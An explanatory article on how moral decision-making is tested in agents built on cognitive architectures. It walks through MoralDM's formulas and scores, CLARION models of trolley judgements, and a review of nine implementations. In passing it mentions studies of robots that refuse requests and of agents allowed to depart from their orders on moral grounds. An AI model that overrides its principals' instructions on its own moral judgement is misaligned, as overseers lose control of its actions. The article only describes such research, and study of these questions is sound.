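# How moral decision-making is evaluated in agents built on cognitive architectures

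## Cognitive architectures and what a moral experiment on one consists of

A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind, written as a computer program. It fixes how memory, attention, reasoning and action selection work and connect. Researchers add knowledge to it to build models of many tasks. Psychologists use such programs as theories of human thought, and engineers use them to run software agents and robots. Soar, one of the oldest still in use, dates from 1983.

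Most task models concern ordinary matters, but a small body of work applies the same designs to moral decisions, such as whether to push one man off a bridge to save five others, or whether a robot should obey an order to photograph people in a washroom. To judge whether such a system has succeeded, some researchers compare its answers with people's. Others inspect the steps of its reasoning, check that it works as designed, or ask people to rate it.

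### One decision from start to finish

Consider a program that models someone leaving for work on a wet morning. Perception comes first: the sound of rain enters the program as a symbol, roughly "rain, outside, now", and sits in a small short-term store. That symbol then triggers a search of long-term memory. ACT-R, a widely used architecture, gives every stored fact *i* an activation level:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ + e

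Bᵢ is higher for facts that the person has used recently and often. Each item *j* in mind adds activation, which depends on the item's weight, Wⱼ, and the strength of its association with the fact, Sⱼᵢ. The last term, e, is random noise. Because rain is strongly associated with umbrellas, the fact "the umbrella is in the hall cupboard" gains activation, and the simulated person usually recalls it first. Occasionally the noise prevents this, and the simulated person goes out without an umbrella, as real people sometimes do.

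The architecture then selects an IF-THEN rule. Suppose one rule is to fetch the umbrella if it is raining and the umbrella is in the cupboard, and another is to leave now if the train departs in four minutes. Both rules apply, so the architecture uses a standard procedure to pick one. Here it picks the umbrella rule, which sends a command to the module that controls movement. The hand opens the cupboard, and the cycle starts again with the changed scene.

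The facts about umbrellas, cupboards and trains belong to the task model. The architecture's short-term stores, activation equation and procedure for choosing among rules stay the same when a researcher substitutes facts about hospital patients or runaway trolleys. Any evaluation has to account for this division, because a good moral answer may come almost entirely from the rules the researcher wrote rather than from the architecture.

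Six architectures matter most for the moral experiments:

- ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational), mainly the work of John Anderson and Christian Lebiere at Carnegie Mellon University, combines a memory for facts with IF-THEN rules and draws on experiments with people.
- Soar, the creation of John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, is meant to supply the fixed building blocks of a general agent that can plan, solve problems and understand language.
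- CLARION, from Ron Sun's research group, separates implicit processes from explicit ones and models how the two interact.
- LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, runs in cycles, about ten a second, that link conscious contents, memory and action selection.
- DIARC is an architecture for robots that selects actions to meet goals, many of which come from spoken commands, as Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, describe.
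- ARCADIA gives attention the central place; its users Bello and Bridewell (2017), in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, want agents that people could hold responsible for what they do.

Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, gave one reason to use these architectures for morality, with LIDA as their example. Philosophers and cognitive scientists had each stressed a favourite mechanism (reasoning, sentiment, heuristics, an inborn moral grammar), but few had asked how all the mechanisms work together. They argued that many moral decisions need no special moral faculty, because the mechanisms that handle decisions in general are enough. If they are right, an architecture that can handle the umbrella decision should also handle many moral cases once it has the relevant knowledge.

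### Two aims

*Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes the three ethical theories that builders of moral agents mostly draw on. In utilitarianism, the right action is the one that brings the greatest net well-being for everyone. In deontological ethics, it is one that follows the moral rules or duties that apply in the situation. In virtue ethics, it is what a person with virtues such as justice, courage and temperance would do.

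All three are normative theories, which state how one ought to act. Descriptive ethics studies how people actually judge and behave. Experiments on cognitive architectures can be divided in the same way. A human-modelling study succeeds if the system judges or behaves as people do, errors included, while an agent-building study succeeds if the system acts as its designers think it ought to. In *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, Hajdas (2025) reviewed nine implementations and classified three as human-modelling and six as agent-building.

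Whether a program's moral verdict counts as a success depends on whether the aim is to model human judgement or to build an agent that follows a particular moral theory. In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) explains that a judge who looks at outcomes will approve of killing one person to save five, other things being equal, while a judge who holds killing to be absolutely wrong will refuse whatever the numbers. Suppose that most participants in an experiment refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five, and that a program also gives the verdict "do not push". The program has succeeded as a model of human judgement but failed as a utilitarian agent, because four more people die than if the man had been pushed.

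The difference affects how to read words like "accurate". When Bretz and Sun (2018) report in *Two Models of Moral Judgment* that a CLARION model based on human motives is more accurate than a rival, they mean that it fits human data better, not that its verdicts are morally better.

Experiments that use the same architecture can have different aims. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014), in *LIDA*, intend their design both for agents that replicate human experiments and for agents that do real-world tasks. ACT-R has its roots in psychology, but the designers of a persuasive storytelling robot used it as an engineering framework and did not try to match human performance.

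### The parts of a moral test

Every moral test of such a system has six parts, whether or not the researchers state them: a case, an encoding of the case, a set of permitted responses, an answer key, a score and a conclusion.

The case is the situation in which somebody has to judge or act, such as the footbridge version of the trolley problem. A person can read it as a story, but most of these programs need an encoding, a version in symbols, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. An encoding of the footbridge case might contain only two facts about pushing the man, that one person dies and that five live. If the program has a rule against using people as mere means, the rule would not apply. If the encoder adds the fact that the push uses the man's body to stop the trolley, the rule applies and the same program gives a different verdict. A verdict is therefore evidence about the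 program and the encoder's choices together, and a reader who sees only the English story cannot tell how much those choices affected it.

The permitted responses are the answers the system can give. According to Hajdas, the agent in the ARCADIA study decides only which of two coloured keys to carry back to base. A simulated social agent in another study can hit, yield, greet or ignore. The CLARION models rate how permissible an action is on a scale. A short list of responses makes scoring easy, but it excludes much of what a thoughtful person might do at the footbridge, such as shouting a warning or asking whether the push would stop the trolley.

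Researchers score an agent's verdict against an answer key, which may be the majority answer of a group of people, the opinion of experts, the output of an ethical theory or a range of acceptable answers. In their survey, Zhong and colleagues distinguish the source of a system's ethics from the evaluation of its decisions, but in agent-building studies the two often coincide. Jackson and colleagues, for example, gave their planner a rule against taking pictures in a washroom and then checked that it produced no plan to take one there. Passing such a test is good evidence that the system applies the rule when planning, but it cannot be evidence that the rule is good, since the same people wrote the rule and the answer key.

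The score measures how closely the responses match the key. It may be the share of verdicts that agree, the distance between the system's ratings and people's, or a single pass or fail. Finally, researchers draw a conclusion about the system from the score, and the scale of the test limits what they can conclude. A test of one privacy rule in four kinds of room supports a claim about that rule and that planner. It does not show whether the same robot could handle two conflicting rules, or a situation for which nobody had written a rule.

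### What nine implementations used as evidence

The fullest comparison of evaluation practice in this field is Hajdas's review, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. It covers nine systems, each with a different architecture, and no study used a shared benchmark or common criteria. According to the review, three studies compared their system with human data or findings, one ran a user study, and one relied on visual inspection of the agents' reasoning. The other four described no formal validation and only stated which actions the agent should take for a run to count as a success.

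| Architecture | Aim | What the system decides | Evidence, by Hajdas's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARION | Human-modelling | How permissible an action is in trolley cases | Human ratings and response times |
| eBICA, a design with simulated emotions | Human-modelling | Whether to hit, yield, greet or ignore | Behaviour of human participants |
| MONE, a model of brain areas | Human-modelling | Whether to eat food that belongs to another | Findings from neuroscience |
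| ACT-R | Agent-building | What to say in a dialogue about COVID-19 rules | User study |
| Cogent, a platform for building agents | Agent-building | Whether to launch a drone strike that may kill civilians | Visual inspection of the reasoning |
| DIARC | Agent-building | Whether to obey an order that involves taking pictures | No formal validation |
| LIDA | Agent-building | Whether to finish feeding a patient when another call comes | No formal validation |
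| Soar | Agent-building | Whether to obey, partly obey or refuse a request for food | No formal validation |
| ARCADIA | Agent-building | Which of two keys to carry | No formal validation |

All three human-modelling studies used facts about people as the standard for correct answers, while five of the six agent-building studies had no outside check on whether the agent behaved well. This is partly because psychologists have already collected human judgements on trolley cases, whereas nobody has a comparable set of agreed right answers for a robot that feeds patients.

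Hajdas's account matches the original papers broadly but not in every detail. The DIARC study by Jackson and colleagues does have a section headed "Validation", but it reports the kind of test Hajdas describes, in which the researchers fixed the desired result in advance and the planner delivered it "as expected". They replayed recorded sensor data and did not have the robot carry out its plans. Hajdas's summary table also wrongly gives this robot the job of enforcing social distancing. In the scenario, the robot is told to report who is in a room, and the pandemic is mentioned only as a reason for not gathering students around the robot.

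The ACT-R user study had 63 participants, but Hajdas's table lists 64. In the study's dialogue, the agent brings up an allergy to masks and asks the user to imagine having it, whereas the table describes the user telling the agent about the allergy.

More importantly, the review is inconsistent about the eBICA study. Its main text calls the study's comparison with people quantitative, but its appendix notes that the study gave no specific performance figures. The MONE study checked its results against published findings on the brain, not against participants' answers. The three studies counted as having human evidence therefore rely on very different kinds of evidence, and the review clearly describes a numerical comparison only for the CLARION study.

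The review has other weaknesses, most of which Hajdas admits. One researcher did all the work in ten weeks. Hajdas extracted information by reading the papers and by questioning NotebookLM, a Google tool that uses a language model to answer questions about uploaded documents, and then checked the quotations it returned. Hajdas did not verify the original researchers' claims about their own systems. The only architectures named in the search terms were ACT-R, Soar and LIDA, so the search would find a paper on another architecture only if it used the phrase "cognitive architecture", unless the paper turned up in some other way.

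The selection also seems inconsistent with its own rules. Hajdas excluded studies that use neural networks, yet the nine include MONE (MOral Neural Engine), the model described in *Neurocomputational model of moral behaviour* (Plebe, 2015). It learns guilt about stealing food by seeing the victim's angry face. CLARION also contains neural networks; the "CL" in its name stands for "Connectionist Learning", and connectionism is an older word for the neural-network approach. Applied strictly, the rule would have removed two of the three human-modelling studies.

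For these reasons, the finding that no architecture appeared twice is a better description of the sample than of the field. Jackson and colleagues, for example, build on earlier work in which a DIARC robot checked whether it was permitted to do what a person had asked. The lack of a shared benchmark seems more likely to hold across the field, because the nine systems make such different decisions that it is hard to see what single test they could all have taken.

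None of the nine studies set out mainly to learn what an architecture contributes. According to Hajdas, the researchers in each study started with a moral question and then picked an architecture that seemed to suit it. Hajdas judges that many of the agent-building systems do not improve on solutions that use no cognitive architecture, and recommends experiments that run different architectures on identical moral tasks. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) shows what such a controlled comparison can look like, although its agents do not use a classic cognitive architecture. It gives five agents the same kind of rescue task and the same planning machinery, and varies only the rules for when an agent may depart from its orders on moral grounds. Differences in the agents' conduct can then count as evidence about those rules.

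## Agreement with human verdicts, case by case

The most direct way to score a human-modelling study is to run the program on dilemmas that psychologists have already put to people and count how often its verdict matches the one most people gave. MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, is a useful example because its designers published enough detail to follow one dilemma from the English text to the verdict.

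In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) built MoralDM from general-purpose parts: a reasoning engine, a language parser, a program that finds analogies, and 1.2 million everyday facts from the ResearchCyc knowledge base. MoralDM does not run on any of the six architectures described above, but its parts stay the same from one dilemma to the next, so its evaluation raises the same questions as a test of a model in ACT-R or Soar.

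### From a food convoy to a verdict

The worked example comes from a psychology study, Ritov and Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* (1999). A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. According to Dehghani and colleagues, participants tended not to divert it.

A researcher has to rewrite the psychologists' dilemma in simplified English before MoralDM can process it, using sentences such as "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp." The parser, EA NLU, turns each sentence into logical statements, and when a sentence has several possible readings, the researcher picks one from a list. The program then infers from these statements that "you" can either give the order or do nothing, and what each option causes.

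Next, the program checks for protected values, also called sacred values, which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences. The researchers enter a culture's protected values in the knowledge base by hand. One entry covers people dying, so the convoy dilemma involves a protected value.

The program then adds up the consequences, counting a life saved as plus one and a death as minus one. The order has a utility of 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing has a utility of −900.

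People who hold a protected value often seem to pay less attention to numbers. To imitate this, MoralDM asks whether the two utilities are of roughly the same size. A parameter k, between 0 and 1, sets how rough the comparison is:

- A and B are "close" if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).
- A and B are "distant" if |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|).

Suppose the utilities are 1,000 and 900. With k = 0.2, they are close because their difference of 100 is below the limit of 200. With k = 0.05, the limit falls to 50, so they are distant. A higher k therefore makes the program less sensitive to quantity.

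The program calculates a starting value of k from the two utilities, a and b, and an adjustment, ɛ, from k:

k = 1 − |a| / |b|

ɛ = k / (1 − k) if k < ½, and ɛ = (1 − k) / k if k ≥ ½

If the dilemma involves a protected value, k rises to k + ɛ; otherwise it falls to k − ɛ. The causal structure of a dilemma can also shift k, but does not here. Dehghani and colleagues report that k starts at 0 and ɛ is 1, so the protected value raises k to 1 and the utilities count as close.

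A set of rules then produces a verdict. The program picks the option with the highest utility unless a protected value is involved and the utilities are close, in which case it picks the option that does not violate the value. The code printed in Dehghani's *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009) does this by picking the option labelled as inaction, so the convoy stays on course.

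Doing nothing does not violate a value about people dying, even when 1,000 people die as a result. A later review, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, offers a reason: protected values seldom forbid omissions, because forbidding an omission means requiring an act, and such requirements could create endless obligations.

While the rules run, an analogy module compares the convoy with every solved dilemma in memory. It matches descriptions more by the relations in them, such as what causes what, than by surface details. One stored dilemma concerns a traffic programme that saves 50 lives a year. Moving the money to another area could save 200 lives but would lose the 50, and the stored solution is to leave the money where it is. The structure is similar and the utilities again count as close, which the module requires before it accepts an analogy, so it also recommends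 doing nothing. If the modules disagree, the program uses the rules' answer, and if only one module has an answer, it uses that one.

### A gap between the formulas and the reported result

The printed formulas do not give the result that Dehghani and colleagues report. If k is 0, then ɛ is 0 / (1 − 0), which is 0, not 1. A larger problem is that the utilities are distant for every permitted value of k, because 900 and −900 differ by 1,800 and the limit for "close" is k × 900, which is at most 900. When utilities are distant, the rules pick the option with the highest utility, so MoralDM should send the convoy to the second camp.

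The other accounts of the program have the same gap. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) and Dehghani's dissertation print the same formulas and figures. *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) leaves out the calculation of k but reports that 150 and −150 are almost equal, which its definition of closeness also rules out.

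Ignoring the minus signs does not fix the problem, because the two utilities would then be identical and count as close even without a protected value, whereas the researchers report that they would be distant. The program probably calculated something that the papers do not describe. The reported verdicts may still be correct, but a reader cannot reproduce them from the published formulas.

Even if the reported relation is right, the example shows little about sensitivity to numbers. The utility of doing nothing is always the negative of the utility of acting, so k starts at 0 in any dilemma of this form. According to the researchers, the protected value alone then determines the relation. MoralDM would therefore refuse to divert the convoy whether 1 person or 999 people in the first camp would die.

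### Three tests in 2008

Dehghani and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the answer of most participants in the original experiment. This suits the aim of modelling human judgement, but whether a moral agent should be judged against the majority's answer is a separate question. The 2008 papers do not give the size of the majorities, and a dilemma that split people 55 to 45 would count the same as one on which nearly everyone agreed.

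| Test | Full system | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight dilemmas | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Twelve dilemmas | 11 | 8 | 11 |

The eight-dilemma test used four dilemmas from Ritov and Baron and four from Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*. MoralDM matched the majority every time. On its own, the analogy module failed on the first dilemma, because its memory was still empty, and on two others whose causal structure was unlike that of any stored case. The program added only correct decisions to its memory, so the human majority's verdicts determined which decisions it stored as well as how it was scored.

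The larger test used all 12 dilemmas from Ritov and Baron's first experiment, so the two tests together cover 16 different dilemmas. The rules failed on four of the 12. For instance, in a dilemma about Israeli settlements, the program could not infer that land was a protected value for Israelis. The analogy module solved three of these four, partly by comparing them with other dilemmas, such as one about a nature reserve.

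The remaining test measured how the analogy module improves with experience. The researchers took the first eight dilemmas and built every possible library of one to seven solved cases, 254 in all. They tested the module with each library on every dilemma missing from it, for a total of 1,016 decisions.

As the library grew, correct answers became steadily more common (r = 0.97) and failures to answer became rarer (r = −0.95). Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant. All 1,016 decisions concern the same eight dilemmas, so these trends are weak evidence of how the module would handle new ones.

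### What a trivial rule would score

A score of 8 out of 8 is impressive only if the test is hard. One way to check is to score a trivial baseline rule, such as "always do nothing", on the same cases. Dehghani and colleagues did not report a baseline. They reported p < 0.005 for the perfect score, which is consistent with a comparison against guessing, since the chance of getting eight yes-or-no questions right by tossing a coin is 0.0039. But beating random guessing is not very impressive if the correct answers follow a simple pattern that a baseline rule could match.

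Dehghani and colleagues write that participants chose the option with the smaller overall utility in all eight dilemmas. If so, the rule "always choose the option with the lower utility" also scores 8 out of 8. Nobody would defend this rule as a moral theory, but it agrees with participants as often as a system with a parser, a large knowledge base and two kinds of reasoning.

The original data suggest this description is not quite right. Waldmann and Dieterich wrote two versions of each of four stories. In one version of the bomb story, a bomb is about to kill nine restaurant guests, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb.

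In all four stories, participants leaned towards acting when the action redirected the threat, and against acting when it put a person in the threat's way. Acting always saved more people, so in half of the variants participants favoured the option with the higher utility. In one of these variants, destroying a torpedo saves six soldiers but kills three others. Dehghani lists this case among MoralDM's eight cases. In their paper on order-of-magnitude reasoning, Dehghani and colleagues say only that participants "often" chose the option with the lower utility.

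Each participant in the original study saw only one variant of a story and rated the proposed action from 1 ("definitely not") to 6 ("definitely yes"). In *MoralDM*, however, Dehghani and colleagues describe the four stories as choices between the two variants, such as throwing the bomb or throwing the guest, and report a score of 4 out of 4.

These uncertainties affect which baseline rule is best, but they do not make the test much harder. Under any of the descriptions, a simple policy gets every case right by doing nothing in Ritov and Baron's dilemmas and, in the other stories, acting on the threat but never on a potential victim.

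The key evidence on the twelve-dilemma test is a remark from the same research group. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) explain that they left out their other dilemmas, all from psychological experiments, because the right answer was always "do nothing", so a system could do well by chance. They do not say which dilemmas these were.

"Do nothing" is probably the correct answer in all twelve dilemmas, but this is not established. Dehghani and colleagues state that in all twelve, utility theories fail to predict participants' answers. In the examples they describe, acting has the higher utility, so the answer these theories fail to predict is to do nothing. But they do not list the correct answers, and they also say that the two options in each dilemma have equal utilities, which their own traffic example contradicts.

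If "do nothing" is the right answer in all 12 cases, a rule of always doing nothing scores 12 out of 12, one more than MoralDM. The analogy module's score of 11 would then mainly reflect how often it finds an analogy, because every stored solution would be "do nothing" and almost any analogy it accepts would lead to the right answer.

### Protected values and the answer key

MoralDM treats a protected value as something a whole culture shares, but psychologists measure protected values person by person. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, describe how Ritov and Baron measured them with a dilemma about a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam would save those species but wipe out 2 others downstream.

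Participants first say whether they would open the dam, then give the largest number of lost species at which they would still open it. That number divided by 20 is their threshold, and a low threshold suggests that the person cares little about quantity. Later, participants say whether causing the extinction of fish species is unobjectionable, acceptable for a great enough benefit, or never acceptable. Those who choose "never" count as having a protected value.

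Ritov and Baron found that people with protected values showed more omission bias, a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. The majority verdict used to score MoralDM combines people who hold a protected value with people who do not. It also omits the thresholds, which would be the natural data for testing whether k captures sensitivity to quantity.

The link between protected values and sensitivity to quantity also depends on how researchers ask the question. Bartels and Medin gave 74 students three of the dilemmas, including the one about the convoy. Half of them answered in Ritov and Baron's format, and the more protected values they held, the less sensitive to quantity they appeared (r = −0.57). The other half said whether they would act if acting caused 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the harm of doing nothing. In this group, students with more protected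 values appeared more sensitive (r = 0.38).

For the convoy dilemma alone, neither difference was statistically reliable, partly because so many students had a protected value for human life. Still, the overall reversal is a problem for MoralDM, which always becomes less sensitive to quantity when a protected value is present. This behavior fits the results from one way of asking the question but conflicts with those from the other.

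The human verdicts used for comparison can also vary by culture. Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran. About two thirds treated human life as a protected value, but 79% of those with a protected value in the convoy dilemma chose to divert the trucks, and 81% of those with one in the fish dilemma chose to act. Many explained that it was right to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one. In the other two dilemmas, about trading forest land and moving financial aid between factories, most people with protected values chose to do nothing, as the theory predicts.

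Dehghani then added a rule for cultures that regard such sacrifices as moral, and MoralDM matched the Iranian answers in all four dilemmas. This shows that the program can represent the Iranian pattern, but not that it can predict it, because the rule was written in response to the same answers used to test it.

The rule also selects the option with the highest utility, so its verdict in the convoy dilemma is the same as a utilitarian's. Dehghani argues that the two types of choice differ because people who make a sacrifice still hold the value sacred. The evidence for that difference is in participants' explanations, which a score based on verdicts does not include.

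### Pairs designed to be confusing

Blass and Forbus designed a harder test using only Waldmann and Dieterich's stories, in both variants, which gave four pairs of very similar dilemmas. In each pair, people generally accept the action in one variant and reject it in the other. On this test, the strategies "always do nothing", "always act" and "save the most people" each score 4 out of 8.

They explain the human pattern with the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but not as the means of preventing it. Waldmann and Dieterich prefer the explanation that people focus on whatever the action directly affects and give less weight to victims in the background. Both explanations imply the same answers for all eight dilemmas, so a perfect score cannot show which is right.

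Each dilemma took a turn as the test case, and the system could draw on solved versions of the other seven. Blass and Forbus tried every subset of those seven as its memory. Three of them always have the same correct answer as the test case and four have the opposite one, including its near-twin. The researchers compared four ways of searching the memory:

- Exhaustive search compares the test case with every stored case. It finds the best match but would be too slow for a memory of human size.
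- Search over cases uses MAC/FAC, a model of how people are reminded of past events. It makes a quick comparison of content, keeps up to three candidates and then compares their structure in detail.
- Search over generalisations first merges similar cases into composites, in which details that few of the cases share drop out. MAC/FAC then searches the composites.
- Search over both uses MAC/FAC on composites and individual cases together.

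The system then checks each match for consistency. Suppose the test case is throwing the bomb onto the patio, and the system retrieves the story about throwing a guest onto the bomb. The analogy implies that the harm in the patio case is the means of saving the others. This contradicts the information the system already has about that case, so it rejects the match and tries another.

Blass and Forbus point out that, because of this check, the system gives either the right answer or none. The accuracy they report is therefore coverage, the share of trials in which the system found a usable match.

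Search over generalisations did exactly as well as exhaustive search, and with seven stored cases both reached 100%. Search over individual cases came close to 100% with four stored cases but fell to 75% with seven. Blass and Forbus explain in a supplement that in larger libraries, misleading cases can fill the few candidate places before the system reaches a good match.

The supplement also shows that coverage rises with experience mostly because a larger memory is more likely to hold a matching case. Without a matching case, no method could find the answer, while a single one was nearly always enough. The chance that a random library contains at least one of the three matching cases is 43% with one stored case, 71% with two, 89% with three, 97% with four and 100% with five or more.

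Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary, but suggest that reasoning from generalisations models human moral reasoning more faithfully than reasoning from individual cases does, because it was accurate and found the answer after few attempts. That makes it the better method for this task, but they had no data on how people search their memories for such cases. Their claim that it is more human-like depends on psychological theory, not on a closer match with human behaviour.

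They also report that their exhaustive search beat the original MoralDM, which reached at most 75% "across the same eight test cases". But according to Dehghani, half of the original eight cases came from Ritov and Baron, so the two sets cannot be identical, and part of the gap may come from the different dilemmas.

### The encoder's influence

A match with human verdicts means less if researchers encoded the case to produce it, instead of following conventions chosen for independent reasons. Dehghani and colleagues call this danger tailorability. Their main protection against it was the language parser. Several other projects used the same parser, and its concepts came from an existing knowledge base, so the team had less freedom to invent a convenient description for each dilemma.

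The protection was only partial, because a researcher still rewrote each story and chose between possible readings. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Computational Narrative Understanding*, Tomai explored a way to settle some ambiguities from the role each sentence plays in a story, and tried it on Aesop's fables. In the larger test, the parser could not translate eight of the twelve dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand, without the main safeguard.

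Experimenters can also adjust the program itself. The analogy module accepts a match only if its similarity score passes a threshold. Dehghani chose the threshold, 0.45, by trying six values on four dilemmas picked at random from the test set. The module's results on those four dilemmas are therefore not fully independent evidence.

Blass and Forbus used the parser for all eight of their dilemmas but made small corrections by hand, for example to state that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die. They also added the right choice and the reason for it to each solved case. The reason includes whether the harm is the means of preventing the greater harm. Before looking for analogies, the system uses built-in rules to determine whether this is true of the test case.

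The researchers write that the system followed the principle of double effect "without being given it explicitly". Nobody wrote the principle into the program as a rule, but the researchers had already picked out the one distinction that separates the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones and labelled it in every example. The experiment shows that the system can apply that distinction to a similar story, but not that it could have discovered for itself that the distinction matters.

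## Agreement with ratings, response times and social behaviour

A yes-or-no score like MoralDM's doesn't measure how strongly people favour a verdict. Psychologists often collect more detailed data, such as ratings of how acceptable an action is, the time people take to answer, or how they behave when they meet other people. A human-modelling study can use these data to test whether a program reproduces the strength and speed of people's judgements as well as their direction.

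### Two measures of fit

Researchers usually calculate the mean human rating in each condition of an experiment, run the simulation many times under the same conditions, and average its ratings too. They then compare the two lists of means, most often with one of two statistics.

Correlation, r, measures whether the lists rise and fall together. If hᵢ is the human mean in condition *i*, mᵢ is the model's mean, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all conditions, then

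r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that one list falls in step as the other rises. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical distance between the lists, in points on the rating scale. For n conditions,

RMSE = √[Σ(hᵢ − mᵢ)² / n]

The two statistics can disagree completely, as these invented ratings of three actions show:

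| Human means | Model means | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 | 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 | −1 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the model ranks the actions and spaces its ratings evenly, as people do, so the correlation is perfect. But it rates the actions 3, 2 and 1 points too low, which gives a root-mean-square error of √(14/3), or about 2.2. In the second row, the model's ratings are all close to the human means, but it ranks the actions in the reverse order. A study that reports only the more favourable statistic can hide either fault.

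Simulations often measure response times in processing steps rather than seconds, so researchers have to choose how long a step lasts. This choice does not affect the correlation with human response times, but it can make the error large or small.

### Two CLARION models of the same judgements

*Two Models of Moral Judgment* compares two competing theories, both of which Bretz and Sun implemented as CLARION models. In CLARION, explicit rules and implicit, learned tendencies to act both propose behaviour, and either can guide the other (reviewed in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, 2026).

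Model 1 is based on a theory proposed by the psychologist Joshua Greene and several collaborators, in which automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgements, while controlled thinking drives characteristically utilitarian ones. In this account, the thought of pushing the man off the footbridge triggers a quick emotional objection, which a person must overcome to approve of the act. According to Hajdas, Model 1 represents this conflict using CLARION's subsystems for action and reasoning, with the emotional answer arriving before the calculated one.

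Model 2 rejects the strict division between emotion and reason. It starts from motives, which CLARION represents as drives, such as those for food, belonging and fairness. The architecture calculates the strength of a drive roughly like this:

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus is how relevant the situation is to the drive, and the deficit is the person's inclination towards that drive. The gain is a scaling factor, and the baseline is the drive's resting level. Two people can judge the same dilemma differently because their deficits differ. Drives influence both implicit and explicit processes, so a quick reaction and a considered answer can both reflect what a person cares about.

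The human data include judgements from experiments by Greene and colleagues on personal force, described in *Pushing moral buttons* (2009). Personal force is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim, as in a push. Greene and colleagues separated it from physical contact and closeness, and found that it affects moral judgement independently of both. It makes an action seem worse only when the agent intends to harm the victim as a means of saving others, not when the harm is a side effect.

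When people perform a second mental task while making moral judgements, their utilitarian judgements slow down but their deontological ones do not. The emotion-reason theory explains this easily, because the second task uses up the capacity that controlled thinking needs, but a rival theory must explain it differently.

Bretz and Sun compared the models' ratings and response times with those of people. According to Hajdas's summary, Model 1 reproduced part of the human pattern but failed on impersonal dilemmas, in which the agent harms someone at a distance, for instance by pressing a button. Model 2 captured all the major aspects of the data. Bretz and Sun preferred Model 2 for this accuracy and because it accounts for other findings as well as those psychologists had used to support the emotion-reason theory. They concluded that motivation may explain moral judgement better than a simple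 contest between emotion and reason.

Capturing the major aspects of a pattern is a different achievement from matching its numbers, and for the data on personal force the pattern is the more informative of the two. Consider some invented ratings, in which a higher number means more acceptable:

| Case | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm, with muscular force | 3 | 3.5 |
| Intended harm, without it | 5 | 4.5 |
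| Side effect, with muscular force | 6.5 | 6 |
| Side effect, without it | 6.5 | 7 |

In this simulation, muscular force lowers the rating by one point whether or not the agent intends the harm, which contradicts the main finding of the experiments. The correlation is nevertheless 0.94 and the error only half a point. Model 2's success on the qualitative pattern is therefore stronger evidence than a high correlation alone would be.

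It is not clear whether Model 1's failure counts against the dual-process theory or only against the way the model implements it. Greene replied to critics that they had conflated the theory with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, and that the two are independent. If so, a program could fail on impersonal dilemmas because of how its designers connected the theory to that distinction, even if the theory is correct. Bretz and Sun built both Model 1 and the model they favoured, which outperformed it. Defenders of the emotion-reason theory might have written a better version of Model 1.

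The result also provides little evidence about CLARION as an architecture. Both models run on it, and one fitted worse than the other, so the better fit is due mainly to the theory of motivation. CLARION provided a ready-made system of drives in which to express that theory. A comparison within one architecture cannot show whether the theory would fit as well in ACT-R or Soar.

### Hitting, yielding, greeting and ignoring

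Ratings measure what people think of an action in a story. eBICA, an architecture Alexei Samsonovich presented in 2013, provides something closer to actual behaviour, because its agents meet repeatedly and choose each time whether to hit, yield to, greet or ignore one another.

Each agent forms emotional appraisals of itself and of the others. Samsonovich adds moral schemas, which set a normal value for how an agent regards itself in relation to others. When the agent's appraisal drifts from this value, the schema changes the probabilities of the four actions to correct the deviation. For example, if an agent's schema ranks it below its neighbour but a run of successful fights has raised its opinion of itself, the schema could make yielding more likely and hitting less likely, even though the agent's emotions favour another fight.

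According to Hajdas, the evaluation compared a group of virtual agents only with a group in which virtual agents and human participants interacted. Samsonovich used statistical and qualitative analysis to test whether the schemas could reproduce human-like social behaviour, such as maintaining a hierarchy, and concluded that they could. That conclusion is hard to check without performance figures. The study's plans for future work included testing whether moral schemas can match human behaviour in small groups, which suggests that the match was still largely a hypothesis. It is therefore safer to treat the study as a demonstration of human-like behaviour than as a measured fit.

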